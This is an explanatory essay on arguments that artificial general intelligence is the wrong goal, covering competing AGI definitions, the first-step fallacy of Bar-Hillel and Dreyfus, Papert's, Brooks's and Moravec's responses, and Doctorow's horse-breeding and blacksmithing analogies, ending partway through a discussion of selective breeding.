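# Arguments that artificial general intelligence is the wrong goal, and the analogies behind them

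## What artificial general intelligence means, and how people argue that it is the wrong goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to perform nearly any intellectual task that a person can. People use the term to distinguish this goal from specialised systems, which handle one task or a narrow family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Several of the largest AI companies say that they are trying to build AGI. Critics object for very different reasons, including doubt that such a machine can be built and fear that someone will succeed. Many argue by analogy, comparing AI research to breeding horses, blacksmithing, climbing trees, or trying to fly by copying birds.

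### Where the term came from

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They admitted that the computers of the day might be too small, but thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

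The field then produced mostly specialised systems. Chollet (2019) suggests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers may have succeeded only at narrow tasks because those were the only tasks for which they could state the goal precisely and measure progress toward it.

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which Mark Gubrud wrote as a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud emphasized that they could replace people at jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, and warned that rival states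 equipped with them would feel pressure to arm quickly and strike first.

Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. As Goertzel tells it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a former employee named Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" in reply to an email asking for better titles. Goertzel did not love the phrase, but the book came out in 2005 and the name stuck. He concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and some critics have since built an argument on that point.

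Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now part of Google. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Legg put the phrase on the front page of the company's first business plan in 2010, making DeepMind the first company to treat AGI as a business goal. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 and also took AGI as its mission. In April 2026 its chief executive restated that mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also circulates a working definition. Each of the three companies has fitted its definition to its own plans.

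### Three definitions

Some definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person, ability by ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call a system AGI if it matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, divide it into ten parts (reasoning, working memory, visual processing and so on), and give each part a tenth of the total score, so that 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Google DeepMind proposed a similar scheme with ten faculties in March 2026, but Kahn reports that it compares the machine with the median of a sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

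OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this definition leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means. Counting by jobs, hours or wages would give different answers. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used a much cruder definition, under which AGI was technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. An excellent specialised system could meet that definition if enough people paid for it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work.

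Chollet rejects both ways of measuring, because builders can give a system skill at any task by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so the skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill comes largely from the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it started with. The test built on this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the hidden rule. Even ARC scores can mislead. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

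The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. If a company trained a system separately, at huge expense, on each of ten thousand occupations, the system might do most paid work and still learn very poorly. A system that had only just been switched on might learn as fast as a bright child but be unable to do most paid work yet. Aguilera Briones applied the definitions to a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The ability-by-ability and learning-efficiency definitions did not, and the economic ones could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing labour.

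People also confuse how general a system is with how capable it is. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. People who now say "AGI" often mean superintelligence, a machine far better than the best people at nearly everything. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has already arrived comes from this confusion.

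Better measurement alone is unlikely to settle what AGI means. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that the word "intelligence" both describes and praises, as "health" does, so every definition includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. A definition that leaves out physical skill, for instance, ranks mental abilities above manual ones. They also warn that sceptics tend to treat ideas of AGI as more uniform than they are.

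### What "the wrong goal" can mean

At least seven different claims go under this heading.

- Current methods will not get there. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling, which means improving a model with more computation, data and parameters, is no law of the universe and would not solve the core problems. As R&D World reports, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), has since praised Marcus's case about the limits of language models. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) is milder: its objection is to the "shortcut" of pursuing AGI directly before the intermediate abilities are in place.
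- Nothing could count as general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) is a formal version. "Human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and nobody has an agreed list of tasks or an agreed way to add abilities together.
- No feasible learning process could produce it. Here the machine may be perfectly possible on paper, but finding it by learning from data would take more computation than anyone could ever have. This would rule out methods that nobody has invented yet, as well as today's.
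- A human-like machine is the wrong product. People already exist, the thought goes, and a tool with a stated purpose is more useful and easier to check.
- Nobody can make a general system safe. The worry may be that a machine with an open-ended list of uses defeats testing, or that it escapes control, or, as with Gubrud, that rivals will not wait.
- AGI would not bring the promised benefits. Altman expects cheap, powerful AI to raise everyone's quality of life, especially through new science. The objection is that medicine and prosperity often wait on trials, money and politics, and not on a shortage of intelligence.
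- The goal distorts research and politics, whether or not anyone reaches it. For Aguilera Briones, whoever fixes the definition also fixes the moment when people can say "we have arrived", and that moment moves company valuations and can trigger or delay regulation.

Each of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong. If language models turn out to be a dead end, some other method may still work, and the result could be safe or unsafe. If a company builds a safe AGI next year, hospitals may still need years to test each new drug. If nobody ever builds one, the money spent trying is still gone. So when a new model solves a problem that sceptics had called out of reach, that is evidence against the claim that current methods are a dead end, but almost no evidence about the benefits of AGI.

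These arguments also support different advice. Someone who doubts current methods has a reason to change them, but may still strongly want AGI. Doubts about feasibility are a reason to spend the money elsewhere. Only the safety claim gives a direct reason to stop other people from building AGI, although harm to research and politics might justify some public limits.

Some of the claims contradict each other. If no feasible process could ever produce AGI, then AGI itself is not dangerous, because it will never exist. A critic can avoid the contradiction by arguing that AGI is probably impossible but would be dangerous if someone did build it. Or the critic can argue that the danger lies in the attempt, because companies chasing an impossible goal will put unreliable systems in charge of things that matter. That second argument is consistent, but it needs evidence about how companies and their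 customers behave.

The claim that AGI has no clear meaning is in tension with the claim that current methods will fall short of it, since the second claim only makes sense if AGI means something specific. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) makes the related point that denying AGI is possible already assumes that some specific definition could be given.

The strength of each objection also depends on the definition. The complaint about human-like products applies to a standard that scores machines against an educated adult. It applies much less to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI only by results, or to Gubrud's definition, since he said that the machine need not resemble a brain. The complaint about benefits is harder to make against the charter's definition. A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work would have large economic effects more or less by definition, so a critic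 of that goal has to argue about who would gain, or about goods that nobody buys and sells.

### How to test an argument from analogy

In an argument from analogy, someone compares a familiar case, the source, with a disputed case, the target. They list ways in which the two are alike, note another feature of the source, and infer that the target has it too. The psychologist Dedre Gentner describes analogy as one system of relations holding across different sets of things, which need not themselves be alike (Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*). Pointing out that a computer is not a horse therefore does not answer a comparison between AI and horse breeding.

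The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, sets out a better way to judge an analogy than counting resemblances. The approach goes back to the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who put the two cases side by side in two columns. The horizontal relations are the resemblances between the columns, and the vertical relations connect the features within each column. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, meaning that the shared features must help to bring about the feature that the argument carries over to the target. She added that the argument fails if the target is known to lack something essential to that causal process.

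Bartha thinks the causal requirement is slightly too strict, since a strong statistical link is sometimes enough, and mathematicians reason by analogy with no causes at all. Bartha's own version has two conditions. The source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference known to block it. The comparisons that critics of AGI use are nearly all about why some enterprise succeeded or failed, so for these comparisons the conditions amount to asking what produced the outcome in the source and whether that cause is present in the target.

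In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets may well have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun as Earth does, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons. Applied to Mars, this argument omits the things that life on Earth seems to depend on most, an atmosphere and liquid water. Easwaran's *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book of the same name, describes how later discoveries changed the strength of the analogy. It weakened greatly when scientists discovered that Mars lacks both, then recovered, as an argument about ancient life, when researchers learned that Mars had both several billion years ago. The cold of Mars looked like a serious difference until biologists found organisms living in Antarctic ice. The small size of the Martian moons may matter a good deal, though it sounds trivial, because they are too small to raise tides and some scientists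 suspect that life on Earth began in tide pools.

A difference between the source and target of an analogy weakens the argument only if it involves the cause of what happened in the source. The word "disanalogy" should refer only to differences of this kind. The person who offers the analogy has to explain why things happened as they did in the source, and the person who rejects it has to show that this cause is missing from the target.

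On Bartha's account, as Easwaran explains it, even an analogy that passes both tests can rarely do much more than make its conclusion plausible, in the sense of worth investigating. That is less than people tend to assume. Reid's argument gave astronomers a reason to look for air and water on Mars, but it could not establish what they would find.

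## Why early successes may not be steps toward general intelligence

When a machine does something no machine has done before, somebody usually calls it a first step toward artificial general intelligence. The standard objection is about sixty years old and grew out of failures in machine translation. People mostly remember it as a joke about a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is on its way to the moon. Everyone knows that a tree has a top, but it is much harder to find out whether a method of building AI has a similar limit.

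### Bar-Hillel and the Dreyfus brothers

In the 1950s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on translation by computer. The early programs replaced each word with its dictionary counterpart, and many researchers came to feel that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel (1960) called this an illusion in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. He argued that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

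Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959) gives an example of a sentence that is hard for a machine to translate. A boy has been looking for his toy box, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." A human reader knows that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, so "pen" must mean a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out, because programmers would have to supply an unlimited number of facts about the sizes of things and whatever else people know.

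The term "first-step fallacy" is also Bar-Hillel's. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel described researchers who get a computer to do something for the first time and then treat the remaining work as a technical exercise. Bar-Hillel answered that going from nothing to a poor performance is a much smaller step than going from a poor performance to a good one. Machine translation had borne this out. American government agencies spent about $20 million on it in ten years, and in 1966 a National Academy of Sciences report found that it had produced nothing useful and had no prospect of doing so soon.

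The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, made a more radical version of the objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He was answering forecasts like the one the AI pioneer Herbert Simon made in 1957, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1960 the chess program that Simon and two colleagues had written lost to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus saw the same pattern of quick success and unexpected trouble in game playing, problem solving and translation. The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree had made progress toward reaching the moon. The version in which a monkey climbs the tree comes from his brother Stuart, an engineer,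 as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

Bar-Hillel thought AI researchers were heading in the right direction but underestimated the distance. Dreyfus found this too generous. In his view, an easy step counts as a first step only if there is some reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal, and he suspected that some of the celebrated steps led in the opposite direction.

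### The argument in premises

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Engineers using some method get a machine to do something new, which brings the machine closer to AGI on some measure.
2. A gain like this is progress toward AGI only if more work with the same method could eventually get there.
3. The method has a ceiling somewhere below AGI.
4. So the gain is not progress toward AGI.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third premise, which people often replace with the weaker claim that nobody has shown the method can reach AGI. The weaker claim implies only that the gain is not yet evidence that AGI is within reach. That is a fair point, and Dreyfus made it well. Feigenbaum and Feldman had written that no argument or evidence showed an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their sentence as the words of a fifteenth-century alchemist, who could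 say just as truthfully that nobody had found an insurmountable hurdle on the way to the philosopher's stone.

But a lack of proof that early successes lead to general intelligence does not prove that progress will stop short of it. Dreyfus made the stronger claim, that progress will stop, in 1965, when he wrote that the boundary was near and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". In 1972 he mostly asked AI researchers for a reason to expect success.

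*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, an online post, replaces the tree with Mount Everest, whose summit is about 8.8 km above sea level. The moon is about 384,400 km away, so a climber who starts at the coast and reaches the top has covered about 0.0023% of the distance. Energy is arguably a fairer measure, since most of the work of a moon trip lies in escaping the Earth's gravity. Raising a kilogram to the summit takes about 0.09 megajoules, and sending it as far as the moon takes roughly 60. By this measure the climber has done about 0.14% of the job, but still can't reach the moon by climbing.

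A climber on the summit of Everest can't reach the Moon by climbing because climbing needs rock and the rock ends there, not because 8.8 km is a small fraction of 384,400 km. A driver who has gone 8.8 km of a 384,400 km road journey has covered the same fraction, and many old cars have been driven the full distance. The analogy tells us something about AI only if some AI method also depends on something that runs out.

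### Seeing a ceiling before reaching it

A climber who gains 300 metres a day for 29 days makes steady progress until reaching the summit, then gains no more height. On day 28, the climber's log looks the same as it would on an endless slope. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling, and the climber could have expected the summit only by knowing something about mountains.

People did get such a warning in one famous case in AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. In its basic form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose we want it to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input must be enough by itself, so both weights must be larger than the threshold. With neither input on, the total is zero and the perceptron must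 stay off, so the threshold cannot be negative. With both inputs on, the total is then more than twice the threshold, so the perceptron switches on when it should stay off, however it is trained.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of such results in 1969, and Mitchell counts it among the causes of the slump in AI funding that followed. Their proofs were correct, but a network with one more layer solves the problem easily, and the networks behind modern AI have many layers. So people can sometimes prove a method's limits in advance, but the proof covers only that method, and a fairly small change may remove the limits.

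Even without a proof that a method can't reach its goal, there may be weaker signs that it won't. Each new gain may take more resources than the last, but Dreyfus noticed that this also happens on continuous paths. A spacecraft, for example, needs more and more energy to speed up as it approaches the speed of light. A more telling sign is a total score that rises while one necessary part of it stays the same. GPT-5's total on the ten-part scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, included a zero for storing new long-term memories. If that ability needs a different method, a system could improve at everything else until it scored 90% and then stop. It would look much closer to AGI than the climber looks to the moon, but like the climber, it would need a different method to get there.

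### What Dreyfus thought computers could not do

Dreyfus expected early progress in AI to stall. He argued that a digital computer can take in only separate, explicit, unambiguous facts, whereas people handle much of life without ever making the facts explicit.

In chess the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move, so a program has to ignore most of them, and any rule for doing so will sometimes discard the winning move. A human player just notices that a rook is undefended. The problem is worse at a racetrack, because no list of things that might matter is complete. The horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every such possibility, and it would sometimes go wrong if it left some out.

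In language the difficulty is circular, because a word's meaning depends on its context, and the context is made of other words. Dreyfus (1998), a lecture, gives a later example. Jack already has a kite, Janet plans to give him another, and someone warns her that he will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite. A programmer could add a rule that people do not want two of the same thing, but the rule is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and those exceptions have exceptions.

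On these grounds the 1965 paper sorted intelligent activities into four kinds, two open to computers and two mostly or wholly closed.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict in 1965 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | Open | Routine |
| Simple formal | Nim, noughts and crosses, checkers | Open | Routine |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs in undecidable areas of mathematics | Open only to a small extent | Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, AlphaGo beat a leading Go champion in 2016, and AI systems now prove open theorems |
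| Non-formal | Riddles, translation that depends on context, varied or distorted patterns | Closed to digital computers | Neural networks running on digital computers do all of these |

Dreyfus had written that significant progress on the two difficult kinds would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", whose only existing model was the brain. This was wrong as a forecast about digital computers, because the machines that now translate and play Go are digital, though much larger than those of his time.

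Dreyfus was largely right about the method most AI researchers used in the 1960s and 1970s. They wrote down facts and rules by hand, and this stalled on common sense, much as he had predicted. By 1992 he had narrowed his criticism to this method. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he called it a dead end, conceded that nobody had proved it impossible, and welcomed neural networks as a rival. A network learns from examples, so nobody has to list the exceptions to each rule. It also avoids the circle in which a word's meaning depends on its context and the context depends on the meanings of its words. A modern language model doesn't settle the meaning of one word before starting on the next, but revises its numerical representation of each word layer by layer, using the words before it.

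Some people now cite Dreyfus's 1965 paper as a prophecy about today's systems. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* questions this revival, and that criticism seems right to the extent that Dreyfus was arguing against handwritten rules. Anyone who uses his tree analogy against language models needs a new explanation of why progress with those models would stop.

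### Papert's reply

The most detailed early answer to Dreyfus was Papert's (1968) *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an MIT memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Papert accuses Dreyfus of incompetence on nearly every page, but also separates three claims: that computers have some limit, that AI has stagnated, and that the limit is close.

Papert thought the first claim, that computers have limits, was useless without saying where those limits are. No program can draw a round square, but neither can a person. The racetrack example proves only that a machine will sometimes overlook a fact that matters. People often do the same, so the argument rules out an infallible machine but not one with ordinary human intelligence. Claiming stagnation requires a way to measure progress, and Dreyfus had relied mostly on the field's earliest programs. As for the limits being near, Dreyfus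 had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play one written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that his sentence had been a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction.

Papert's best argument was that Dreyfus kept treating the failure of one procedure as the failure of every possible procedure. Dreyfus had suggested that checkers was programmable because a machine could look at all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert showed with simple arithmetic that it could not. With five possible moves at each turn, looking twenty moves ahead means checking 5 to the power of 20, or about 95 trillion, sequences. At a microsecond each, a computer would need three years to choose one move. This limit on exhaustive search could be calculated in advance, but checkers programs still played well because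 they used cleverer methods.

He also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the machines of the first decade could not do a task, one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might. This objection looks far-sighted now that scaling has improved neural networks so much.

Papert was less accurate about how to reach machine intelligence. He believed that intelligence would emerge from a great deal of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, and he expected the main obstacles to be money and a shortage of talented people. But the expert systems of the 1980s, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, proved brittle outside the cases their developers had foreseen. Researchers had instead lacked knowledge of how to build intelligent systems, an obstacle that Papert's own list calls a "theory barrier", as distinct from a limit of the machine itself. *AI prediction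 case study 2*, a later assessment of Dreyfus's forecasts, concludes that the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have taken seriously the possibility that Dreyfus was partly right, and watched whether the cycle of success and stalling continued.

### Mitchell on what looks like progress

Mitchell's 2021 paper restates the first-step fallacy as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People called Deep Blue a first step in an AI revolution, IBM used similar words for its question-answering system Watson, and others described the language model GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, argues that the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum has always been common sense.

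Mitchell adds an explanation of why people misjudge progress. We judge how hard a task is by how hard we find it. Chess and Go seem to demand the highest kind of thought, while recognising a face or walking down a crowded pavement feels effortless, because evolution has made us so good at these tasks that we do not notice the work. A machine that wins at Go therefore seems closer to general intelligence than it is.

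The names of tests can make early successes look more general than they are. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension" and a program beats people at it, newspapers report that computers read better than people, although the test covers only a small part of reading. The program may even have learned a shortcut, a statistical pattern in the questions that lets it answer correctly without the skill the test is meant to measure. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Mitchell told a workshop that it is also a mistake to treat intelligence as something pure, separate from the limits and goals of a particular kind of creature. If so, there may be no single path from narrow to general intelligence.

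These are good reasons to distrust a measure, but they do not show that a method has a limit. GPT-3 is an awkward example for Mitchell because later models in the same series became more general. The score on the Hendrycks scale, which tests many abilities at once, more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Besides making the models bigger, engineers trained them to follow instructions and to solve problems by making attempts that were scored. If that counts as the same method, GPT-3 was a step toward something considerably more general. A critic could equally say that the added training made it a different method.

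### Brooks's balloons and aeroplanes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has worked out the longest version of the comparison. In Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, AI research from 1956 onward got people into the air in hot-air balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, then supplied the engine for powered flight. Brooks expects the results to matter as much as aviation did, which changed war, trade and travel, and he expects engineers to replace deep learning just as they replaced the engines of 1903. (Other writers use flight quite differently, to argue that a flying machine need not resemble a bird.)

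In this comparison, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the moon. Improving aeroplanes for a hundred years will not get anyone there, because the trip needs rockets, which share some technology with aeroplanes but work on different principles. We also do not know how strong the equivalent of gravity is for intelligence. On a planet with Earth's density and twice its diameter, gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago nobody could have said whether chemical rockets could reach the moon from Earth, and Brooks thinks we know as little about intelligence today.

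Brooks's analogy is more careful than the one about the monkey, because it allows an invention to be hugely valuable and still lead nowhere near AGI. But if we do not know what human-level intelligence requires, it is hard to see how he can be sure that improved versions of current methods will not produce it. We are sure about aeroplanes because we know that wings need air and that the air runs out, but Brooks never identifies a comparable limit on current methods. He admits that he held the belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards, so the comparison explains his opinion but gives other people little reason to share it. The writer Cory Doctorow's comparison with breeding faster horses in the hope of a locomotive has the same structure, and also leaves open how we can know that current methods will fall short.

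A reader commenting on the essay raised a different objection: there may be many useful intermediate systems between today's AI and human-level AI, each of which teaches researchers something, whereas there is only empty space between the Earth and the moon. The reader suggested the synthesis of organic molecules as a better model. People once believed that it required a vital force, but chemists gradually learned to make more and more complex molecules. This also counts against the second premise, because work on a method that never reaches the goal can still produce parts and knowledge that the eventual method needs. One reply to *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* points out that even a mountaintop has some use to a rocket engineer, because the air there is thinner.

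### Moravec's flood

Hans Moravec, also a roboticist, offered the opposing picture in the late 1990s. He described human abilities as a landscape and the growing power of computers as water slowly flooding it. The water had first covered the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memory, and was then reaching the foothills of chess and theorem proving. Abilities such as moving about, coordinating hand and eye, and dealing with other people were on the peaks, which Moravec expected the water to cover within about half a century.

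Walking ranks above theorem proving because, as Moravec observed, reasoning is a recent and thin layer in human evolution, while perception and movement have been refined for a billion years. Mitchell uses the same observation, so the two agree that chess is much lower ground than it looks. Mitchell takes this as a reason not to be impressed when a machine reaches that ground, whereas Moravec would expect the water to be there by now.

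Moravec and the Dreyfus brothers disagree about whether more of the same progress will eventually reach every ability. Moravec pictures abilities as a landscape in which each has a height on the same scale, and computer performance as water that will cover one after another if it keeps rising. The Dreyfus brothers picture a gap between the abilities a method can reach and the rest, which more of the same effort does not cross. An early success is therefore a step toward general intelligence in Moravec's picture, perhaps a small one, but may not be a step at all in theirs.

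Neither picture can show which is right, because whether someone puts the goal on the moon or on a hill depends on whether they already believe there is a gap. Most of the history fits both. Computers became good at chess, Go and translation, as Moravec would expect. Yet Deep Blue could only play chess, and translation had to wait for a different method, so these successes could also be separate trees. A better test is whether one system, built in one way, gains abilities that its makers did not work on separately. Large language models have done this more than any earlier system, which is evidence that many abilities involving text are connected. It tells us much less about the abilities on Moravec's peaks.

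The water in Moravec's flood stands for computing power, so his picture could turn out false, for instance if machines became enormously faster and still could not tidy a room. Many people who use the metaphor today take the water to mean whatever engineers come up with next, including methods nobody has thought of yet. No obstacle can ever stop a flood defined that way, so its past rise is no evidence that today's methods will be enough.

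## The comparisons with horse breeding and blacksmithing

Cory Doctorow, a Canadian-British science fiction writer and technology activist, compares machine learning to breeding horses and to hammering metal. Like tree climbing, both methods have a known limit. We also have an equation for breeding and more than a century of measurements, so we can say fairly exactly what stops it and look for the same obstacle in machine learning.

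### How Doctorow's argument changed

The original comparison is in Doctorow's *Full Employment*, a July 2020 column for the science fiction magazine Locus. He wrote that he could see no path from continuous improvements in machine learning to a general AI, any more than from continuous improvements in horse breeding to an internal combustion engine. The column was mostly about jobs, and he did not explain the comparison further.

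Doctorow gave his reasons that November in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*. He describes machine learning as finding which things tend to occur together in its training data. A doorbell camera learns the arrangement of shapes that usually makes up a face but not what a face is, so it sometimes mistakes melting snow for a face and alerts its owner. Because the system learns that things go together but not why, he argues, it cannot detect its own mistakes.

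He then turned to blacksmiths. People understood pistons and expanding gas long before anyone built an internal combustion engine. The best smith could hammer metal into something close to a piston, and might get a working one after many failures. But the engine would be unreliable, and making it reliable would require casting and machining instead of hammering.

Doctorow used the horse comparison again in a December 2025 speech, which he published as *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*. (A reverse centaur is a person who works as a machine's assistant.) He said that putting more words and chips into a "word-guessing program" would not make it sentient, just as breeding faster and faster horses will not lead a mare to give birth to a locomotive. His June 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, has nearly the same line.

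| Version | Familiar method | What it never produces | Counterpart of the method in AI | Counterpart of the missing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Breeding better horses | An internal combustion engine | Improving machine learning | General AI |
| November 2020 | Hammering metal | A reliable engine | Improving statistical inference | Understanding, and also consciousness |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | Breeding faster horses | A locomotive | Adding text and chips to a language model | Sentience, superintelligence |

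Doctorow presents the November column as making the same point as the July one, but its claim is stronger. In July he wrote that he did not see a path, and in November he wrote that there was none. His subject also narrowed, from the whole field of machine learning in 2020 to one way of improving one kind of system by 2025. Many AI researchers would reject what he said in 2020 but agree that more text and more chips are not enough by themselves.

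The missing result also changed. General AI concerns what a machine can do, whereas sentience is the capacity to have experiences. A machine might do all of an engineer's work without feeling anything, while a mouse presumably feels a good deal but can't do engineering.

Doctorow makes two claims, one about understanding and one about reliability, and links them by arguing that a system without understanding can't notice its own errors. But either claim can be true without the other. A pocket calculator understands nothing and almost never gets a sum wrong, while a mathematician who understands multiplication will still make mistakes in a long calculation. The horse comparison suits the claim about understanding, since a horse and an engine are different kinds of thing. The piston comparison suits the claim about reliability, because a piston can be closer to or further from the right size.

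### What selective breeding does

A breeder lets only the animals that do best on some trait have young. The simplest description of what happens next is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

Here S is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their generation, and R is how far their offspring will be above that average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on, rather than from food, training, luck, or combinations of genes that break up in the next generation.

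Suppose a herd gallops at 60 km/h on average and the breeder mates only horses that average 62 km/h, so S is 2 km/h. If heritability is 0.2, R is 0.4 km/h and the foals will average 60.4 km/h, because most of their parents' advantage came from things that foals do not inherit. Racehorse generations are roughly ten years apart, so ten generations of this breeding would take about a century and add 4 km/h.

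Even that assumes that S and h² stay constant. As helpful gene variants spread through the herd, the horses become more alike, so the breeder has less variation to select from and progress usually slows.

Racehorses show some of this. Secretariat won the 1973 Kentucky Derby in just under two minutes, and no winner in the next fifty years beat that time. In 2008 the biologist Mark Denny concluded that the winners of the three most famous American races had stopped getting faster by the 1970s. Patrick Sharman and Alastair Wilson later studied a much larger set of British races and found that speeds over middle and long distances seemed to be levelling off, but sprinters were still getting faster.

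Other breeding programmes have gone much further. In 1896 researchers at the University of Illinois began with 163 ears of maize whose kernels were just under 5% oil on average. Every year they planted seed from the oiliest ears. After about a hundred generations the kernels were around 20% oil, far above anything in the original ears.

This is possible because oil content depends on many genes, and no plant starts with the best version of every one. Suppose there are 50 genes and a plant has an even chance of getting the better version of each. The chance that it gets all 50 is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, so nobody will find such a plant by searching a field. But selection can bring the better versions together over many generations, and mutations supply some new ones.

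Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised old and modern strains of chicken on the same feed to measure the effects of breeding. At eight weeks, birds of a 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kg and birds of a 2005 strain about 4.2 kg. The modern birds are also more prone to leg and heart problems, since breeders selected mainly for meat.

The Illinois maize shows that even breeding can produce something that was not in its starting material, which makes it a good answer to the common complaint that machine learning cannot. However, breeding chickens to more than four times their former weight has not made them a different kind of animal.

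### Why a mare never gives birth to a locomotive

Breeders can select only for traits that already vary among their horses. Some foals have slightly longer legs or larger hearts than others, but none has any part of a boiler. Each animal in the line must also live long enough to breed, so a breeder can't reach an engine through thousands of generations of intermediate forms that don't function as horses.

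The comparison is odd, though, because "locomotive" names a kind of machine, whereas most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do and leave open how it works. A fairer question is whether breeding could produce a horse that performs like a locomotive. The steam engine Mallard reached 203 km/h in 1938, and the fastest racehorses reach about 70. At 0.4 km/h per generation, breeders would close the gap in about 330 generations, or 3,300 years.

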